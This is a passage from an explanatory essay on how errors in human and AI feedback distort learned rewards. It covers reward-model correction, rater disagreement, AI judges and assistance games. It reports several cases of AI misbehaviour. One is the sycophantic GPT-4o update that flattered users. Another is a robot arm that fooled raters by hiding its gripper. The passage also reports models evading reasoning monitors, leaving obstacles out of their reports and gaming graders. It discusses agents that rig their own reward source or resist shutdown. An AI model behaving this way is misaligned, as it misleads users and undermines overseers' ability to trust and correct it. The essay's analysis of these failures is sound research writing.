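Fresh labels cost money, so some researchers reuse old ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) weight each old comparison and refit r̂. To get the weight, they divide each reply's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, then multiply the two ratios. In the earlier example with the overrated illness, training made the honest email and the invented illness 1.46 times as likely and the rude email 0.54 times as likely. A comparison between the honest email and the invented illness would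 get a weight of 1.46 × 1.46 = 2.13, and one between the honest and rude emails would get 1.46 × 0.54 = 0.79.

This makes r̂ more accurate on the replies that the policy now gives and less accurate on those it no longer gives. It helps when r̂ is too simple to match r* everywhere, but it adds no information about replies that nobody compared.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise forum posts. The gold reward scored its summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after three rounds with refitting. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, where, for example, a different model improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

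The re-weighting may not be the main reason for the improvement. The weights are ratios of probabilities, which can be enormous for long replies, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of π0. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, training with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from the new penalty.

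*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the learned reward at every training step without new labels. It feeds the policy's internal activations into the part of r̂ that produces the score, then retrains that part on pairs made from the replies that r̂ itself scored highest and lowest. The win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on the summarising task and from 28.4% to 34.5% on a chat benchmark. Replacing the activations with random noise removed the gain on the chat benchmark. These tests had no gold reward, and the chat results depend on another AI model's verdicts. If r̂ gives the invented illness the highest score, this procedure will train it to prefer the illness more strongly.

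### What a gold reward leaves out

Gao and colleagues include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. When they used a small learned reward to choose the best of 10 answers, it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it selected one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and this drop looks like overoptimisation. From 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

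In these experiments, the answer that the gold reward model scores higher counts as better, even if people would prefer another. The gold reward model makes its own mistakes, and a policy that exploits them appears to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people actually want, and say the main limitation of their study is that it does not capture this difference. They add that the reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, which could make the results differ from those with human raters.

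The errors in the labels are also mostly random. Aouad and colleagues drew each label independently, Coste and colleagues reversed labels regardless of the replies' content, and Xie and colleagues reversed a random selection. Such errors average out as M grows, so it is not surprising that the same law holds with noise or that robust methods recover most of the loss. The short-sighted oracle in *B-Pref* is an exception, because it always gives more weight to the end of a clip. A gold-reward experiment could include raters who believe invented excuses by having one model write the labels and a better-informed model score the results, but someone would first have to decide what those raters believe.

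Replacing the gold reward with another judge does not solve this if that judge also provides the training labels. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summarising experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, in place of the gold reward. The win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 70.4% with their method. But GPT-4.1 nano both provided the training labels and judged the finished summaries, so if it rates longer summaries higher, learning to write longer ones would count as an improvement.

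## Evidence from human raters, AI judges and deployed systems

Researchers can choose the errors of a simulated oracle, but they have to discover those of a real one, usually without a true reward to check its answers against. Instead, they use substitutes such as a game's own score, agreement between raters, or users' reactions after a product's release. Each substitute misses some kinds of error.

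### People watching robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that came with a score, which they hid from the agent. Human raters read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, 700 pairs for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. For comparison, a program answered the same kind of question by picking the clip with the higher score.

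On most of the robotics tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. On most of the games, human answers did about as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often matched 3,300 from the program. Random error would have this effect, and a developer can compensate by asking more questions.

Two tasks did not fit this pattern. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, although the one trained on the program's answers eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers did much better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This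 systematic bias happened to help the agent early in training, as the raters' preference for overtaking did in Enduro.

The comparison is rough. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the program's results average three or five, so luck may explain some of the differences. For two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers did the rating. On another, a contractor disrupted the learning by departing from the usual schedule. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, the 10% share of random answers that they built into the fit.

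OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a different kind of error. A robot arm that was supposed to grasp objects instead moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it seemed in the video to be holding the object. More answers would not have helped, because every rater watched the same misleading video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Lang and colleagues' hidden error messages are a similar case, since there too the agent earns reward for what the rater sees. A simulated oracle that reversed one answer in ten would still have marked this behavior down nine times out of ten.

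Raters also need to see the agent's current behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The program answered the comparisons in this test, so the failure came from poor coverage rather than rater error. They also tried asking about the pairs on which several learned rewards disagreed most, but this was less dependable, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

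Some behaviours have no existing score to learn from. The researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, but found the resulting flip much less elegant. This was an informal test, since they supplied the comparisons and judged the flips themselves.

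### How often experts agree

Judging a research plan takes much longer than the few seconds a rater needs to see whether a robot is upright, and even experts often disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement by asking experienced safety researchers to score AI safety research proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. The researchers also stated how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

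Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored each of the 135 proposals. Baig and colleagues then counted how often the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched those of researchers from the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce agreement half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
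|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. The researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only when one of them was strongly confident after discussing the proposals. In those cases, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when that researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, although only 18 pairs met this condition. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that agreement rises with the score gap.

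Stated confidence therefore provides information that a plain choice between two options does not. However, only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion had strongly confident answers, so training a learner on those alone would discard four fifths of the data and exclude the proposals that left experts unsure.

If two raters err independently and are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so their agreement rate gives an estimate of their accuracy. Agreement of 53% would mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% would mean 80%. At 62% accuracy, it would take a majority vote of about 43 researchers to settle one pair with 95% confidence, and at 80% about five.

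By the same formula, raters disagree more often than they err. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their simulated labels because people disagree at about that rate. But two raters who each erred 15% of the time would disagree on about a quarter of the questions, so randomly reversing 25% of labels probably overstates the noise that causes this disagreement.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Raters who share a bias can agree on the wrong answer. If 95% of raters fell for the email with the invented illness, two raters picked at random would agree about 90% of the time. Raters with different views can also disagree without either having made a mistake.

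To see why the researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to help classify the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
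| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and confusing text account for 23% of the disagreements. They are the closest to the random error in simulations, since a more careful reading would probably remove them. Another 44% come from expectations and values that a researcher would presumably still hold the next day. Repeating the question would not remove those differences, and pooling the answers would turn them into hidden context. The classification is rough and covers ten people and one unusually difficult kind of question, but it suggests that a single r* plus noise poorly describes raters who disagree this much.

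Asking the same rater the same question twice would measure noise more directly. Baig and colleagues did collect two scores from each researcher, but the researchers had a discussion in between, so a changed score may reflect a good argument rather than a mistake in the first score. Measuring agreement also can't detect a bias that everyone shares, such as a preference for long or confidently written proposals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models. If tone is a poor guide to a model's reliability, raters who rely on it would teach the model to sound confident.

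Careful answers also take a lot of time. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them. The whole study took about 90 hours of expert work to produce a final benchmark of 92 pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. In an hour, one of Christiano and colleagues' contractors could compare about 900 pairs of clips. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired a few contractors instead of a crowd of online workers in order to get better labels. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps, given that it would produce less data.

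### AI judges

An AI judge can answer thousands of questions in the time an expert needs for one, so its accuracy matters. TASTE tests this accuracy on 92 pairs of proposals. The label for each pair comes from a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with these labels 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues consider this a slight underestimate, because for many pairs they had to combine scores from two people who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

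The best AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The worst scored about 41%, and every model except Fable 5 was within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 only just beat chance, but its gap to the human researchers is better established. General ability did not help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on tests of practical work, scored near chance.

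Baig and colleagues found that some of Fable 5's errors lean in a consistent direction, so taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts would not remove all the errors. If they were all independent noise, the majority of 65 fresh verdicts on each pair would raise accuracy from 60% to about 95%. Part of the error does seem to come from too little reasoning, because Fable 5 scored only 48% when its reasoning was kept short.

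One of them concerned the order of the proposals. Swapping two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can easily counter this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the answers, as Baig and colleagues did. Even after averaging, the models most sensitive to order tended to score lowest.

Another bias was harder to spot. Some pairs contained two answers to the same question, and the instructions told both the judges and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. But the models' explanations suggested that fit with the question drove 42% of their verdicts on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

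Fable 5's results suggest how strong the lean can be. According to Baig and colleagues, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18. A judge guessing at random would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

Seeing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Such shortcuts can raise a judge's score without making it better at recognising good research.

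The labels record one researcher's preference, not which project would have succeeded. If the labels and the scores used to check them were equally accurate and erred independently, agreement of 77% would imply that each was right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score 87%, and the test could not reveal a model with better judgment than the researchers. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair to both sides, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. An AI judge may also do much better on easier questions, such as whether an email to a professor gives a date.

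### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Ratings from a product's users cost less than expert ratings and arrive in very large numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI used them in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

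OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company updates its models by reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data.

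Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.4 above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.15. The frank reply still leads by 0.25 with any one change and by 0.1 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and training starts to favour it.

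OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. The results of its standard tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the rest keep the old one, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. The release process had no test for flattery. Because the results were good and only a few testers were uneasy, OpenAI released the model.

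The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B test had little chance of catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up. It had the same weakness as Ackermann and colleagues' experiment in which one model provided the training labels and also judged the results. A larger test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but it would not have shown whether they were right to like it. The few expert testers had far less data, but they applied a different standard, and their doubts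 were the only warning OpenAI had.

OpenAI sees some value in the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply, and they rate it before they know whether the advice was any good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Simulations that reverse labels at random cannot reproduce the bias towards agreeable replies, because random reversals do not favour flattering replies over frank ones.

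This is one of the clearest public accounts of a learned objective going wrong in a product, but it is weak evidence about causes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, gives no figures, and describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without the ratings signal. The ratings may have caused most of the flattery or only some of it. OpenAI also saw the memory feature make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

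The company promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Most of these measures add a source of feedback whose errors are likely to differ from those in users' ratings.

### Grading errors in newer systems

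Much recent training uses automatic checks, which avoid some of these problems. Running code against a set of tests normally gives the same result for the same program every time, so it adds almost no noise. Any loophole in the tests is therefore a systematic error, and the agent is rewarded each time it exploits it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

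Training can make a rare reply with an inflated score dominate the policy, so developers need to find loopholes early, even those a model rarely uses at first. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models to do.

Google scans its training tasks for weaknesses and fixes them. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the safety report for Google's model of that name, quotes the company as saying that its monitors, including checks on the model's written reasoning, help it decide what to fix. Google avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal because the model might then learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

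Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a reason to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

This kind of evidence depends on what a company chooses to measure and publish. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on specification gaming, cheating and overreach, and Mowshowitz notes that the model attempts infeasible tasks less often than its predecessor did. But he complains that Google switches between two older models as the baseline so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly in the results on flattery.

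OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model's successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A grader that reads only the report would reward such omissions, though they could have other causes.

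Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement from using the model and reading other people's reactions, and it can't show that the grader caused the behaviour. Developers' own tests can also miss failures, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

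## Reward learning as a way of specifying objectives

The importance of an oracle's errors depends on how designers use the learned reward. Some treat it as a complete statement of what the agent should achieve. Others treat every reward, written or learned, as evidence about a goal the agent cannot observe, or as a draft to correct. Still others try to train agents without a separate reward model.

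### The learned reward as the objective

Leike and colleagues want the learned reward to specify the whole objective. They note that an agent with a badly specified reward might stop people from switching it off, cause unwanted side effects, or cheat when nobody is watching. They argue that a correct reward would deal with all of these by punishing such behaviour or giving the agent no reason for it. In principle, a suitable reward exists whenever some acceptable behaviour does. For instance, it could give 1 to every acceptable course of events and 0 to all others.

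Learning a reward function rests on two assumptions. The first is that the learner can infer people's intentions accurately enough, which Leike and colleagues think plausible because most people can do it and because machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts. The second is that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes evaluation easier again, since an explanation is easier to check than to write.

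The main objection to reward learning is that evaluation gets harder as tasks exceed the evaluator's abilities. Experts who scored AI safety proposals in the *TASTE* study agreed with one another only about half the time. In response, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, in which people train an agent on judgements they can make unaided, then use it to help them judge the next agent, and so on. In the email example, a helper agent could search the student's messages for signs of an illness.

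This works only if the helper catches errors that the raters miss. Only 40% of the deceived raters chose the honest reply. If a helper spots 90% of invented excuses and the raters trust it, that share rises to 94%. If the helper learned from the same raters and flags only the excuses they would have caught anyway, the share stays at 40%. Leike and colleagues call their proposal a research direction and do not promise that it will succeed.

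### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that whatever reward the designers supply is probably wrong somewhere. They treat this reward as an observation about the true reward r*, made by someone who had particular situations in mind. Their model of the designer resembles the Bradley-Terry model of a rater, in that the designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in those situations has a high true return.

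Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a garden, where it can cross two squares of grass or go round by four squares of path. Each path square gives a reward of −1. The designer can write a reward function that penalises grass, so that the robot goes round, or one that does not, so that it crosses. If the true reward for grass is −3 per square, going round returns −4 and crossing returns −6, so the designer writes the penalty with probability σ(2), or 88%. If the true reward for grass is −1 per square, that probability is 12%. A robot given the penalty should therefore multiply its odds that the true reward for grass is −3 rather than −1 by about 7.4.

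Now the robot meets lava, which was not in the garden and has a weight of 0 in the written reward. Any other weight for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the garden, so the written reward contains no information about lava, and the robot should be as unsure about it as before. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that lava gives a reward of −100 per square, and otherwise expects it to give 0. It can take a short route over four path squares and one lava square, or a long route over eight path squares.

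| How the robot decides | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | −4 | −8 | Short |
| Averages over the possible rewards | −5 | −8 | Short |
| Assumes the worst possible reward | −104 | −8 | Long |

Averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward, so it makes little use of the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, which is the same idea as pessimism about a fitted reward.

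They tested this on small maps where 5% of the terrain was lava, which the designer had not planned for. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that reasoned about the designer mostly avoided it. Reasoning about the designer still worked when the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the robot first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types, because the robot sometimes classified lava as the target.

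A drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids a pot of gold. The method can only recover the true reward if it is among the candidates, and it assumes that designers' errors are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work. One remedy is to gather evidence from more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines them, treating each as an observation of the true reward. A second garden with lava in it would have made the designer consider lava.

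### Agents that can ask

The robot could also ask its owner. In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameters. Because the agent's score depends on the true parameters, it benefits from learning them, which can include asking the person.

Suppose the robot now puts the chance that lava is ruinous at 10%. Without asking, it should take the long route and get −8, since the short one averages −14. If it asks and the owner always answers correctly, it takes the short route 90% of the time and averages −4.4. Asking is therefore worth 3.6, and the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. If the owner answers wrongly at random 5% of the time, asking is still worth about 2.9.

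Systematic error is worse. Suppose the owner has never heard of lava and always says it is harmless, while the robot still assumes the owner is wrong 5% of the time. The robot takes the short route every time and averages −14, which is 6 worse than if it had never asked. Uncertainty about the reward protects people only when the agent's model of their answers is roughly right.

Exact solutions are also usually infeasible, because the agent must plan over everything it might learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a person and a robot can solve in a single round. The person chooses a first action that signals the goal, and the robot interprets it as a signal. Standard methods that infer goals from behaviour cannot distinguish some of these goals, because the actions that signal them are equally good for the task itself.

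Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a larger problem in *AssistanceZero*, training an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The reward is +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early attempts were mistakes. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A network predicts the house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

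| Assistant, with a simulated person | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. When a player broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others. To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a realistic simulated person, which they built from 18 recorded sessions with five players. Simulated people that played almost optimally were poor predictors of real players' moves.

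Training also required a known r* for every practice house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models. Written task descriptions would serve as the hidden goals, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that only fooled the simulated user would then get no reward. But the judge is itself an oracle, and its mistakes would become part of the assistant's objective.

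*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the value-of-a-question calculation directly to language models. Its assistant lists a few guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on household tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 59% of the preferences of users like those in its examples and 56% for new kinds of user. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, the assistant asked less, because acting first was often just as informative.

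Asking more questions does not necessarily make an assistant better. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a paper on training assistants to predict a user's next reply, found that encouraging an assistant to ask more questions lowered its score in mathematics, coding and writing. The users in both studies were language models. Real users may be less patient and less consistent about what they want.

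### Repairing a written reward

Designers who can write a roughly right reward need not throw it away and learn one from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward r_w and learn only a correction g, so that

r̂ = r_w + g.

The correction g starts at zero. Each round, the method trains a policy on r̂, asks the oracle to compare that policy's runs with a reference policy's runs, and refits g to all the answers so far.

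The fit uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood with two added penalties. If r_w already ordered a pair as the oracle did, changing either run's score is penalized. If r_w ordered the pair wrongly, only changing the preferred run's score is penalized, which favors correcting the order by lowering the other run's score. This reflects Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' view that most reward hacking comes from written rewards that value something too highly.

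For example, suppose an agent has four options, and its reference policy always picks C.

| Option | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

The agent first picks A. The oracle prefers C, so the method lowers A's score below 3. After this single comparison, the agent picks B, the best option. A similar problem with 100 options would take about 50 comparisons on average if the learner compared random pairs. But if D were truly worth 12, the agent would never find out, because the oracle would keep preferring B to C, the written reward already ranks B above C, and nothing would prompt the learner to try D.

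Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations, each with a known true reward and a written reward that leads agents to unwanted behavior. A program made the comparisons, with noise from the Bradley-Terry model.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in an epidemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
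| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 |
| Merging motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired reward produced much better policies than every alternative on three of the tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the traffic task. With further rounds, it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task. Learning from scratch was unstable. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato task, one reward learned this way gave the agent a reward every time it entered a square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one square and collected the reward repeatedly. This is the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe.

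The method worked almost as well with a random starting policy as with the usual reference policy. The written reward mattered more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network on the tomato task, the method no longer came close to the best policy. Performance also fell when they made the feedback noisier by halving every reward gap, so that the oracle ordered a pair correctly only 75% of the time instead of 90%. In the insulin task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than the repair process did eventually made the policy worse.

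A practical objection is that the method needs many comparisons. Each one covers a whole run, or a third of a run in the insulin task, and the epidemic task needs thousands per round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the oracle partly because expert answers would have cost too much. Their regret bound applies to a version of the method that explores more widely than the one they tested. For the tested version, they prove only that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That proof assumes noiseless answers based on regret.

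### Doing without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model altogether. It needs no second network and no reinforcement learning, which makes it simpler and cheaper. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and the algebra bears them out. Since the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales, taking logarithms and subtracting one reply from another gives

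r(a) − r(b) = λ [log(π(a)/π0(a)) − log(π(b)/π0(b))].

The method replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model with the right-hand side, then adjusts π to make the raters' answers as probable as possible.

Training the policy directly preserves the raters' mistakes. If 60% of raters prefer the invented illness to the honest reply, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under π0, the illness was 1.5 times as likely as the honest reply. With λ = 1, training multiplies that ratio by 1.5, to 2.25, whether the developers fit a reward first or train the policy directly. Direct training also has the same limits on what comparisons can reveal and the same problems with poor coverage. The developers no longer have a separate r̂ to inspect, although they can still compute the implied gaps from the policy's probabilities.

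*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) goes further and uses no human judgements. It trains a coding assistant, on existing text alone, to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often although it made 38% fewer. No rater can mislead this assistant, but its designers still had to choose the objective. Empowerment is a written reward that stands in for what users want, and it would be a poor substitute for users who only want the job finished.

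### Written principles and rubrics

Developers who use a constitution or a rubric write the objective in ordinary language and have a model apply it. People can read, debate and change the criteria, which is much harder to do with the weights of a fitted reward model. They can also argue over the text about disagreements that a pooled set of comparisons would hide.

The judge is still an oracle, and its verdicts are evidence about what people want. Suppose a rubric for the email gives 1 point for an apology, 2 for a convincing reason and 1 for a new date. An email that invents an illness earns all 4 points. One that admits to bad planning might earn only 1.4 of the 2 points for a convincing reason, for a total of 3.4. Adding a criterion that the reason must be true does not help if the judge sees only the email and assumes both reasons are true. The weights can also be wrong, and the designers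 can forget a criterion just as they forgot lava.

The judge's interpretation of the criteria adds noise. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a small language model mark answers against a rubric that covered contradictions, omissions, relevance and depth, then compared its marks with those of human annotators. The model and the annotators agreed on 41 of 57 answers, or 72%. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each would be right about 83% of the time.

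A rubric is a written reward, so the methods for written rewards apply to it. Designers could correct it using comparisons, or treat it as evidence of what its writers wanted for the prompts they had in mind.

### An agent that steers its own oracle

An agent that learns its reward while acting on it can gain by influencing the feedback it learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child whose goal is to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child whose goal is to be a doctor gets only 1 for becoming one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if asking her lowers the reward by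 1 under either goal, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a reward-learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when its possible reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy for the process does worse than some other policy under every one of those reward functions.

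A learning process that cannot be rigged can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program earns its reward when White wins or when Black wins, and the program plays the matching side. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides. Swapping leaves the odds of each reward at one half, so the process is not riggable. But the program will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To prevent this, the process must be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the answers only reveal a fact about the world that the agent cannot change.

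Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They took the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with one that aimed for whatever the mother would have said, whether or not it asked her.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | True reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
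| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent expects 4.9 because it weights both goals equally until it asks. It does better by not asking, because the answer would replace an easily satisfied goal with a harder one. By contrast, an agent in an assistance game would gain by asking whenever the answer could improve its choice.

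In theory, the fix works for any learning process. The designers tell the agent to pursue the reward that people would have written down if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still tamper with what people actually write, but doing so doesn't help it learn what they would have written. This approach requires the designers to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so preventing manipulation is in tension with being able to correct mistakes.

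The theory concerns an agent that plans for the reward it will end up with. In two-stage training, r̂ is fixed during each round, so a policy gains nothing within that round by influencing the next. An agent that remembered earlier rounds and reasoned about later ones could gain from such influence.

### How close a learned reward has to be

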